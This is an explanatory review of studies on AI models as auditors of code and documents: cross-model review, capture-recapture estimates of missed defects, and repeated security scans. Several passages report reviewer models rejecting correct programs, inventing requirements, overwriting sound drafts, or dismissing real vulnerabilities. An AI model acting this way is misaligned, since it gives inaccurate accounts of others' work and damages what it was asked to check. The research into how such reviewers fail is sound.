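Claude reviewed the artifacts in four ways. In same-session review, it checked the work in the conversation that had produced it. In a variant, it then had to check again, concentrating on parts it hadn't mentioned the first time. In fresh-session review, a new session saw either the artifact alone or the artifact with the request that had led to it. For cross-model review, Song used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request. Each of the ten conditions covered all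 30 artifacts three times, making 900 sessions. Song later excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 with unreliable records.

Song's main score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The library's agent, with 75% precision and 50% recall, would have an F1 score of 60%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't get a good score by flagging every line.

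| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
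| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Artifact and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second look | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the two before it.

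The best cross-model reviewer had an F1 score of 32.3%, and Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session with only the artifact. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 30 artifacts are too few to show that the two are equally good. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally. Recall matters more for knowing what an audit misses, and GPT-5.4's recall was 11 to 13 percentage points higher. Song's significance tests for the ten conditions cover only F1.

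A different developer wasn't enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

### Whether a fresh session helps

The second look in the same conversation was the only condition that scored significantly below the fresh session with the artifact alone. This supports starting a new session rather than asking "are you sure?" in the old one. It is less clear that a fresh session beats a single same-session review, since their scores of 28.6% and 27.1% are too close to tell apart.

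The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which introduced the artifacts and the four Claude conditions, reported a significant advantage for the fresh session over all three alternatives. While reusing the data, Song discovered that in one run of same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Without that run, the advantage over a single same-session review was no longer significant (*p* rose from 0.043 to 0.26).

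The results also vary a lot from run to run. The fresh session scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its three runs, a spread of 13.5 points, while the averages of all ten conditions differ by at most 10.6 points. The first version had tested only the first run.

If a model defends earlier reasoning that it can still see, removing the conversation should change which errors it finds. Song measured the overlap between two reviews with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 59.9% between a fresh Claude session and a same-session review, compared with an average of 52.2% between two fresh sessions. Claude therefore seems to have found much the same errors with or without the conversation. The overlap between fresh Claude sessions and GPT-5.4 reviews was 46.1%.

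A second fresh session finds a few more errors and produces many more false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which used the same 30 artifacts, a second independent Claude review raised recall from 53% to 62%, but findings that matched no planted error rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact. F1 fell, and Song concluded that one round is best. That conclusion depends on using F1 as the measure. A team that would lose far more from a missed defect than from checking four or five extra findings per artifact could reasonably run the second review.

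### What two reviewers find together

Union recall is the share of defects found by at least one of several audits. In the first run of Song's experiment, the fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 each saw only the artifact. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, a union recall of 56.7%.

If the two had found errors independently, they would have shared about 56 × 64 / 150 = 24 and found about 96 in all. The actual total is lower because they overlapped more. Putting the 65 errors that both missed into the formula for two auditors' misses gives a correlation ρ of about 0.31. This estimate comes from only one pairing of runs, and some of the correlation is probably due to errors that are hard for any reviewer. But it is based on an actual search for defects, unlike the correlations measured on benchmark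 questions.

Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64 errors (42.7%). The mixed pair's advantage of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0. The mixed pairs did better whichever runs were combined, matching 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while the Claude pairs matched 30.0% to 42.7%.

The comparison still favours GPT-5.4 because it matched more errors on its own, which is unrelated to its being a different model. Both pairs include the Claude session that matched 56 errors, to which the second Claude session added 8 and GPT-5.4 added 29. But GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors alone, while the other Claude sessions matched only 37 and 29, so they had fewer to add.

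Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, to separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its being a different model. On the 29 artifacts without a failed session, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3. Anyone who can use GPT-5.4 might therefore get most of the benefit by running it twice instead of pairing it with Claude.

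An experiment could settle this by having GPT-5.4 write artifacts too and having both models review both sets. If each model found more problems in the other's work than in its own, it would matter that the auditor is a different model from the builder. If GPT-5.4 found more in both sets, it would simply be the better reviewer. Song proposes a similar design but has only artifacts written by Claude.

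Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer caught two more errors, raising union recall to 58.0%. A larger pool did better in another study. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The study didn't measure false alarms, though, and pooling the systems' findings also pools their false alarms.

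### Code, documents and the errors that both missed

Claude did better on code and the other developers' models did better on documents.

| F1 by type of artifact | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 with request | GPT-5.4 without request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Scripts for talks | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% |

The result for tutorials is the more convincing of the two. All six cross-model conditions, including those with the lightweight Gemini model, scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while all four Claude conditions scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. On code, Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 with the request came from precision (46.9% compared with 35.6%). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% compared with 36.7%), so even for code, these figures don't show that a builder finds more of its own mistakes than an outsider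 does.

Song suggests that a model knows the patterns in its own code and that an outsider brings different expectations to a document. This explanation is a guess, and with ten artifacts of each type, the results could partly reflect which errors happened to go into which tutorial.

After one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, 65 planted errors remained unmatched, or about two per artifact. Repairing the 85 matched errors would still have left planted errors in most of the artifacts.

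Omissions were among the hardest errors to detect. GPT-5.4 with the request matched 58% of factual errors but only 21% of omissions, and Claude in a fresh session matched 48% and 19%. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Unlike a wrong number, missing information leaves no suspicious line for a reviewer to notice. The library's uncapped fine is one such omission.

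### How far to trust these figures

A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It gave three points for citing the right line number and needed only two for a match, so a finding could count even if it described the wrong problem on that line. A finding that correctly identified a defect Claude had introduced by accident counted as a false alarm, so the low precision in Song's table may be partly an artefact of the scoring.

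The matching program compared the words of each finding with a Korean description of the error, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would make the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 look larger than it was.

The level of recall is especially uncertain. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a single fresh Claude review of the same artifacts had a recall of 53%, about twice the 27% in the later paper. Song attributes the higher scores to a matching program that handled Korean word endings better. But the earlier reviews also contained 9.3 findings per artifact, compared with 4.5 in the later paper, and matching can't change how many findings a reviewer reports. So the number of errors that both models missed could be well below 65.

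The Claude reviews have no raw output to check. A Claude session transcribed them into results files, and Song calls the remaining runs "unverified rather than known to be clean". GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 could have had access to the answer key, though none of its findings mentions it.

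The paper is also a preprint by a single author, though Song audited all 900 session records and published corrections that weakened the earlier claims. A check on outside data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes in model responses, was inconclusive. The mixed pair's union recall was 0.5 points higher than that of two same-model reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewers in that data judged whole responses and date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about lists of defects.

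The comparison of pairs is more credible than any single percentage. If the matching program failed to match correct findings equally often for every reviewer, every recall figure would be too low, but the mixed pair would probably still be ahead.

### When the reviewer rewrites the program

An auditor that lists defects doesn't change the work, so another auditor may still find what it missed, and somebody can reject its false alarms. An auditor that returns a corrected program doesn't offer this protection, because its false alarms become changes to the code.

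Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 116 medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote a program for every task. A reviewer that couldn't run code then received the problem and the draft, and had to return either the draft unchanged or a revised program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts broken |
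|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | | |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's reviews greatly improved Codex's drafts, while Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse. Both changes are statistically significant, the second only narrowly (*p* = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). Codex also improved its own drafts considerably by reviewing them, so review can help even when the writer and reviewer are the same model.

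The harm depends on how good the drafts already were. Suppose a share *a* of drafts is sound, and a reviewer fixes a share *f* of the faulty ones and breaks a share *b* of the sound ones. Review raises the pass rate only if

*f*(1 − *a*) > *b* × *a*

Only ten of Claude's drafts were faulty, so a reviewer that fixed three of them would have to break fewer than three of the other 106 (2.8%) to increase the number of sound programs. Codex broke 12.3%. Even if it had fixed all ten faulty drafts, the number of sound programs would have fallen from 106 to 103. Codex's own drafts were weaker, so a reviewer as good as Claude at fixing them could break up to 31% of the sound ones before review stopped increasing the total.

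Xiang and colleagues think Claude tends to repair one detail while Codex, when uncertain, starts over. In one case, Codex replaced a working program for finding medians with a rewrite that failed. However, they didn't count rewrites, and their own list of cases shows the repair they credit to Claude's cautious style as Codex reviewing itself. They describe only one case of Claude fixing a Codex draft, in which Claude removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the answer. This improved the score but didn't involve finding a flaw in the program's logic.

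Claude may also have solved many of the tasks from scratch and made little use of the drafts. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) tested this possibility in *Revision or Re-Solving?* by comparing a reviewer that sees a draft with the same model answering alone. In one pair of models, the weaker answered 33.3% of graduate-level science questions correctly. The stronger one scored 87.4% when it revised those answers and 89.9% when it never saw them. The improvement after review therefore came almost entirely from the stronger model's own knowledge.

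Ning and colleagues found that, on programming tasks, a weak model's draft could mislead a stronger reviewer. The reviewer did better with an empty program outline than with the weak model's draft. When they swapped the roles, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker reviewer.

The scores of Xiang and colleagues fit this account. For these tasks, Claude was best used as the writer. It scored 91.4% when it wrote the programs alone, slightly better than the 89.7% it scored when it reviewed Codex's drafts. Writing alone also cost less, at about 23 cents per task, compared with 44 cents for Codex with Claude as reviewer. Codex scored 82.8% when it reviewed Claude's drafts, which was better than the 71.6% it scored alone but worse than if it had returned every draft unchanged.

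The problems were short and self-contained, and the reviewer couldn't test a change before making it. In a large project, a stronger model usually can't rewrite everything, so a reviewer that finds specific defects would be more useful there than in this experiment. The pass rates also don't measure what share of defects either model would have listed.

### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer that must supply a fix may be more likely to decide that something needs fixing. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested this on more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Five models judged whether each program met its requirements, without running it. One version of the instructions asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third also asked for an explanation and a fix.

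When asked only for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one of the three task collections. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73%. In another collection, the share rose from 36% to 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26% to 36% in the first collection. These models are no longer current, and the large differences among them suggest that the rates won't apply to newer ones.

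The stricter models did accept fewer faulty programs. In the second collection, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct ones it rejected from 184 to 451, which is at least 14 additional false rejections for each faulty program it no longer accepted. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the rejections are used. A person who reads them would waste a lot of work, while an agent that acts on every one would have 267 more chances to break something that worked, as happened when an auditor misread the manual for `grep`.

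When the models rejected correct code, they alleged a logic error in nearly half of their explanations, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. Few explanations were about style or speed, so a reader couldn't dismiss most of these false alarms at a glance.

Song found a kind of false alarm specific to cross-model review. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the model claimed that a feature or tool in the artifact didn't exist. A reviewer trained before a tool came out could easily make that mistake. The estimate is rough because it comes from an unvalidated keyword search.

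Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests and the fix failed or made no difference, they overruled the rejection. Across the five models, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 55% to 16% in the first collection and from 69% to 29% in the second. The models accepted slightly more faulty programs as a result.

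This probably overstates how well the method works, because Jin and Chen ran the benchmarks' own tests, which the correct programs already pass. A team with tests that good could find many defects without an auditor. But running a proposed fix against ordinary tests can also catch damage it causes. If the reviewers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues had been able to run the programs, they might have noticed some of the cases where they broke a sound draft.

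### When a separate auditor helps

Good evidence supports using a model from outside the builder's family when the reviewer only has to accept or reject an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models as judges of their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families, on tasks ranging from mathematics to factual recall. Results improved least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged other families' answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

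Adding more judges to such a decision may not help much. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the best way of combining several code reviewers on a calibration set only tied with the strongest reviewer alone, at 73.5% accuracy. A vote can also discard the one correct opinion. Separate auditors are therefore more useful for compiling a shared list of defects, which keeps every finding, than for voting, provided that somebody checks the findings afterwards.

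On the evidence so far, a builder's developer should add an outside model of similar or greater ability and have it list defects and their locations. This seems most worthwhile for documents, where every outside model in Song's experiment did better than Claude. If only a weaker model is available, it may still find something the builder missed, but it shouldn't be able to overwrite the builder's work.

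UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides, recommends a similar division of labour. Only the builder may change the code, but it doesn't make the final judgement on whether the change is correct. Review rounds are limited, and if the builder and reviewer still disagree and no evidence settles it, a person decides. This arrangement would keep a reviewer like Codex from directly replacing a sound program, although a builder that accepted every suggestion could still do the same damage.

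## What ten identical scans of one program leave out

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned one old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same model, rules and settings. Unlike the AEGIS specifications, which changed between rounds, the code stayed the same, so any difference between two scans comes from the auditor.

The ten scans reported similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but the findings themselves varied. Together, the scans flagged 243 places in the code. Only 56 of these were flagged by every scan, and 55 were flagged by just one. The average scan flagged 55% of the 243.

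### Where the differences came from

Wu and colleagues at IBM derived about a thousand rules from 2,710 fixes for serious, publicly recorded security holes in other software. Each rule names an operation that is dangerous unless the program takes some precaution. For the library's reminder program, a rule might require a check that the address exists before any line that sends an e-mail.

An ordinary program first lists every place in the code where an operation from one of the rules occurs. For Pillow, it found 30,594 matches. A simple filter then discarded places that looked clearly safe, and merging duplicates left 8,115 candidates. An agent running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the code around each candidate and labeled it faulty, a false alarm or undecided. The full system would then try to trigger the suspected faults, but the repeated scans stopped before that step, so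 nobody has confirmed the 243 findings.

No model is used until the agent starts reading, so the agent received exactly the same candidates in every scan. It gave 93% of them the same verdict all ten times. The agent dismissed the great majority of candidates in every scan, and these easy cases make up most of the 93%, which is why that figure looks much steadier than 56 findings out of 243.

In 1,087 cases, a scan lacked a finding that another scan had made. In 1,061 of them (98%), the agent had examined the relevant code and called it a false alarm, and in the other 26 it couldn't decide. The agent judged small batches of candidates from the same file and rule together. If one verdict in a batch changed between scans, the others often changed too, but changes in one batch weren't linked to changes in another. The agent seems to settle on one reading of a piece of code and apply it to the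 whole batch.

A single scan can give an idea of which findings would recur. Findings based on several judgements within a scan that the same place was faulty appeared in all ten scans 73% of the time, compared with 16% for findings based on a single judgement. Even a finding that recurs may be a false alarm.

A second scan added 32 findings on average, and a third added 18. Five scans found 86% of the 243 findings from all ten. That total excludes anything all ten missed, so the percentage doesn't show how many findings another ten scans would add.

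### Estimating a total from the overlap

Capture-recapture estimates how many defects exist from how far separate audits overlap. It works like Mills's formula for planted errors, with the first audit's findings in place of the planted ones. If one audit finds *n*₁ defects and another finds *n*₂, with *m* in common, the second audit's recall is about *m* / *n*₁, and the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

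The audited work must not change between audits, which rules out the rounds on AEGIS. Somebody must also be able to tell whether two findings describe the same defect, and must remove false alarms, because the formula would count them as defects. The hardest condition to meet is that the defects one audit finds must be no easier for the other audit to find than the defects the first one misses.

Song's planted errors show that an estimate based on overlap can be too low when some errors are easier to find than others. In the cross-model experiment, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Song didn't estimate a total from these figures, but 56 × 64 / 35 gives about 102, and the actual total was 150. The two models had found 85 errors between them, so the estimate implies about 17 were left, but there were 65.

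Errors that are hard for both reviewers can explain a shortfall of this size. Suppose half of the 150 errors were easy and half were hard, and each reviewer had a 67% chance of finding any easy error and a 13% chance of finding any hard one. Each reviewer would then find about 60 errors. About 35 of these would be the same for both, nearly all of them easy, even if neither reviewer influenced the other. The formula would give a recall of 35 / 60, or 58%, when the true recall was 40%. Some of the shortfall may also come from correct findings that the scoring program failed to match.

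Two audits by the same model can give an even lower estimate. Song's two fresh Claude sessions found 64 errors, and the formula gives a total of fewer than 80. Auditors that are less independent find more of the same errors, and this larger overlap lowers the estimate of how many remain, which makes the audits look more complete.

### Using ten scans instead of two

The two-audit formula also fails on Pillow. An average scan had 134 findings and a second scan added 32, so two scans typically shared about 102. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of 134 × 134 / 102, or about 176 places, but the ten scans flagged 243.

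With more audits, a tester can use how often each finding turned up. The Chao2 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, does this with findings that appeared once or twice:

*N* = *S* + ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

Here *t* is the number of audits and *S* is the number of different findings across all of them. *Q*₁ is the number of findings that appeared in exactly one audit, and *Q*₂ is the number that appeared in exactly two. The term after the plus sign estimates how many findings never appeared. If many findings appeared once and few appeared twice, the auditor could probably report many more.

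The formula is exact on average if all *N* findings have the same chance *p* of appearing in each audit. The expected number that appear once is *Ntp*(1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1), and the expected number that appear twice is *N* × *t*(*t* − 1) / 2 × *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*t* − 2). Substituting these for *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ in the formula gives *N*(1 − *p*)^*t*, the expected number that never appear.

If some findings are more likely to be detected than others, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the expected number of unseen findings. Chao2 therefore handles hard-to-find defects better than the two-audit formula seems to, but it will tend to underestimate how many there are. It still assumes that the audits are independent and that each finding's chance of detection stays the same from one audit to the next.

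For Pillow, *t* is 10, *S* is 243 and *Q*₁ is 55. Wu and colleagues estimate a total of about 302, which corresponds to a *Q*₂ of about 23:

243 + (9 / 10) × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 302

By this estimate, the ten scans had found about 80% of what there was to find.

Chao2 has no special advantage with only two audits. It gives 103 errors for Song's two reviewers, almost the same as before, and 176 for two typical scans of Pillow. The improvement comes from the extra scans. The Pillow estimate rose to 302 with ten scans, so it might well rise again with twenty.

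### Why 302 is not the number of defects in Pillow

The 302 are places this scanner would flag if someone kept running it with the same rules, filter and model, as Wu and colleagues point out. They had a good way to check how far that figure is from the number of real vulnerabilities, because Pillow's developers disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities after the date of the scanned version, so all 21 were still in it.

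| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Matched by a rule | 7 |
| Left after the simple filter | 5 |
| Reported in at least one of the ten scans | 4 |
| Reported in a typical scan | 1 |

The ten scans found about 80% of what the scanner could report but only 19% of the vulnerabilities that people later found. Repeating the scan helped with the five vulnerabilities that reached the agent, since a typical scan found one of them and the ten scans together found four. It couldn't help with the other 16. Fourteen matched no rule, eight of them because no rule covered that kind of weakness, and the filter removed the other two. In the terms used for repeated audits, these 16 are blind spots with *p* = 0, so they contribute nothing to *Q*₁, *Q*₂ or the estimate.

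False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. In scans of 14 other projects, Wu and colleagues put 2,125 of the agent's findings through the later steps. They rejected 1,099 as harmless or impossible to exploit. For 644 they had evidence from running the program, such as a crash, and for the other 382 they had only an argument from reading the code. If the Pillow findings are similar, many of the 243 are false alarms, and a false alarm that appears in only one scan raises *Q*₁ just as a hard-to-find defect does. So 302 may overstate the number of real defects among the candidates and still be far below the number in Pillow.

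Changing the model made little difference when the candidates stayed the same. Wu and colleagues also ran three newer OpenAI models once each on the 8,115 candidates, and the ten scans with GPT-5 mini already contained 97% to 99% of what each newer model reported. One scan with GPT-5.5 cost about $900, compared with $161 for GPT-5 mini, so several scans with the small model were better value here.

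A differently built scanner is more likely to find something new. On wolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication, Wu and colleagues compared their system with three others, using 64 vulnerabilities disclosed later. Their system found 35 across scans with two models, and the others found eight more. None of the systems found the remaining 21. Four were in files that none of them could parse, and at least one was a mistake that spans successive messages, which a rule about a single operation can't describe.

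### Five scans with agents that search for themselves

In the Pillow scans, the agent judged only the places that other software had selected. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents also decide where to look. Mjolnir audits the firmware and circuit designs that make sure a computer starts only authorised software. One agent reads each file and can search the rest of the project. Another merges duplicate findings, and a reviewer tries to reject those that remain. If a finding survives, a further agent writes a test to demonstrate the flaw, and the reviewer examines the result.

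MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir five times with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on part of Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips. The five scans reported 25 distinct issues. Sixteen appeared in only one scan, five appeared in two, and three appeared in all five. The average scan reported nine issues, about a third of the 25.

MacDonald and colleagues don't estimate a total, but Chao2 can be applied to their counts by hand:

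25 + (4 / 5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 45

On this estimate, five scans found little more than half of what the system could report. The figure is rough because *Q*₂ is so small. If one of the 16 issues found in only one scan had appeared in a second, the estimate would fall to 40, and if one of the five found in two scans had appeared in only one, it would rise to 54. Miscounting one issue is quite possible, because MacDonald and colleagues treated findings within ten lines of each other as the same issue, which can merge two bugs or split one.

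False alarms are probably a smaller problem here than in the Pillow scans. Caliptra's maintainers labelled all 24 findings from the first three scans, and after some disputes were resolved, every one counted as a real security bug. But when more than one maintainer labelled the same finding, from Mjolnir or the simpler agents tested alongside it, they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer cared most about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, while another also counted missing safeguards. The number of "important" defects therefore depended on who judged them, as with the severity grades for AEGIS.

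Mjolnir's scans may overlap less because its agents are allowed to search, so both where they look and how they judge can vary between scans. Ten scans of Pillow with OpenAI's Codex security tool also overlapped much less than those by Wu and colleagues' own system, a difference Wu and colleagues attribute to how a system divides up the work. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

Scanning with other models turned up many more issues. In three scans each, Gemini 4 Argon reported 35 distinct issues, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 16 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported 3. Of the 44 distinct issues in total, 36 were each reported by a single model. The estimate of 45 for Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs Caliptra contains.

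### Real defects that a filter removes

Much of the difference between the models arose in Mjolnir's review. All three proposed similar numbers of candidate findings, but the initial review closed 47% of the findings it received when run with Gemini 4 Argon, 71% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

To see whether the review closed real bugs, MacDonald and colleagues scanned an older release of Caliptra's core firmware. They used 34 security bugs that the firmware's developers fixed after both Gemini models' training data ended. The last row of the table comes from the earlier scans, for which maintainers had labelled all of Flash's findings and a sample of Argon's.

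| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found before review, of 34 | 18 | 19 |
| Known bugs that the review closed | 8 | 2 |
| Known bugs in the final report | 10 (29%) | 17 (50%) |
| Labelled findings that were real | 24 of 24 | 10 of 12 |

The two models were almost equally good at finding the known bugs, but the review discarded nearly half of the ones Flash found. One of the eight discarded bugs had a published security advisory. Someone who saw only the final reports would probably trust Flash more, because all of its labelled findings were real, and wouldn't know about the bugs it had found and then dismissed.

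With Argon, the review's decision to close two bugs is easier to defend. Both bugs left secrets in memory after use, and the reviewer reasoned that an attacker could not read that memory. The developers fixed them anyway as a precaution. Each model also scanned this release only once, so some of the gap between eight and two could be due to chance.

The reviewer's instructions help explain the losses. The reviewer may not call a flaw exploitable without a step-by-step argument from the source code, and it must assume that any code it can't find is safe. If a reviewer of the library's program couldn't find the function that calculates fines, it would have to assume that the function caps them at five euros. This rule removes many false alarms caused by incomplete reading, but it also removes real findings when the proof is in another file.

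Even with these losses, Mjolnir found more of the known bugs than any of four simpler agents without a review stage. The best of those found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. On the runtime firmware, 67% to 79% of the simpler agents' labelled findings were real, a lower share than Mjolnir's. After finding known bugs, Flash still lost more of them in Mjolnir's review than at any other stage.

A filter can also repeat an agent's mistakes. The filter used by Wu and colleagues can learn from the agent's verdicts by looking for features shared by the candidates the agent called false alarms. In a trial on 979 candidates, the learned filters removed 261 that the agent had classified as false alarms and none of the 165 it had classified as faulty or undecided. That check protects only the defects the agent had recognised. If the agent had wrongly dismissed a real defect, the filter could learn to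 discard similar ones before any agent examined them.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured the losses from filtering with older models. The study used 50 alerts that CodeQL, a conventional code scanner, had raised in real Java projects. A manual check found 19 real vulnerabilities and 31 false alarms, and agents then had to tell them apart. The table gives the results for three models running in the same agent software, OpenHands, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The GPT-5 results cover 48 of the 50 alerts.

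| Model | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed nearly all the false alarms but also dismissed 12 real vulnerabilities, two thirds of the total, while Claude dismissed two. GPT-5 still had a higher F1 score (80.0% compared with 77.8%) because Xiong and Zhang scored the agents on how well they identified false alarms. A team that chose its filter by that score would have picked GPT-5.

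Strict filtering doesn't have to dismiss this many real problems. On 50 newer alerts from C and C++ programs, Claude Sonnet 4, running in different agent software called SWE-agent, removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real problems. This result is a little more trustworthy because two people labelled the alerts independently, whereas one person made most of the judgements on the Java alerts. But 50 alerts is still a small sample, and the share of real problems dismissed ranged from one in 28 to two in three, so a team can't assume its own filter will dismiss as few as this one did.

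In the five scans of Caliptra, Mjolnir kept nine of about 30 candidates per scan and discarded the rest. Maintainers labelled only findings that had survived the review, and MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how many of the discarded ones were real. Mjolnir records every finding it closes and the stage that closed it, so a maintainer could estimate that number with only moderate work by rereading a random sample.

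## Carrying an audit method over to other projects and set-ups

Calboreanu improved the auditors' instructions as he learned what tended to go wrong in AEGIS. By round 9 the method suited AEGIS well, but nobody knew whether it would suit anything else. Similarly, the ten scans of Pillow show only how much one scanner's findings vary on one program.

Suppose the library's agent does well with a checklist whose main item is to compare the code with `policy.md`. A museum then uses the same checklist on its ticketing program, which has no written policy. The agent has nothing to compare the code with, so it skips that item and may report no problems even though the code charges children the adult price. The museum could not have predicted this from the checklist's good results at the library.

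Cross-project replication would reveal the problem. It means applying an unchanged audit method to projects that played no part in developing it.

### What a replication needs

The tester has to settle the method, including the instructions, model, stopping rule and scoring, before seeing any results. If the museum's audit goes badly and the tester adds a checklist item about prices, the tester has used the museum project to develop the method and needs a third project to test it.

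It isn't always obvious which projects have shaped a method. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an agent that traces a bug to the change that introduced it. Its developers tested it on more than 285 code repositories and report that it generalised well. But they based the advice in its prompt on 50 cases from the Linux kernel, and they warn that this advice may include patterns specific to Linux. A project may also have been in a model's training data. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) leaves open how well such agents would work on projects whose history is entirely absent from that data.

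To measure recall on new projects, someone other than the auditor must know of defects in them. The tester should also report recall for each project separately, because an average of 50% could mean 50% on each of two projects, or 95% on one and 5% on the other.

Auditing a single system can't show how much a method's recall varies between projects, however long the audit goes on. More rounds on AEGIS would only have given a better estimate of what the method finds in AEGIS.

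### Twenty projects with 2,457 known bugs

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design with 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It took each project as it stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs that its maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Language models reviewed 13,254 recorded changes, identified the bugs that each fix corrected and discarded any that were not yet in the January version. That left 2,457 known bugs.

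Agents then audited the January versions without network access or the later history, so they couldn't look up the fixes. Another model decided whether a finding and a known bug had the same underlying cause. On findings that experts had checked, each run of this model identified 65 or 66 of the 67 true matches and made at most one false match.

Agents told only to audit a whole project did very badly. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, reported 65 findings across all 20 projects, about three per project, and found 0.9% of the known bugs. A reader could easily take such a short report to mean that a project had few bugs.

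Paina and colleagues therefore split the projects into 740 small groups of files and had a new session audit each group, with the rest of the project available for reference. Luna's recall rose to 7.6%. Nine models audited all 20 projects this way, and Claude Opus 5 audited only five, to save money. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, had the best recall on the full set, 20.8%, at a cost of $1,185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 15.2% for $73. Claude Opus 5 found 21.2% of the known bugs in its five projects, about the same as Sol found there at medium effort.

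Recall correlated strongly with the number of findings (0.94). The stronger models seem to have found more known bugs mainly because they reported more findings overall.
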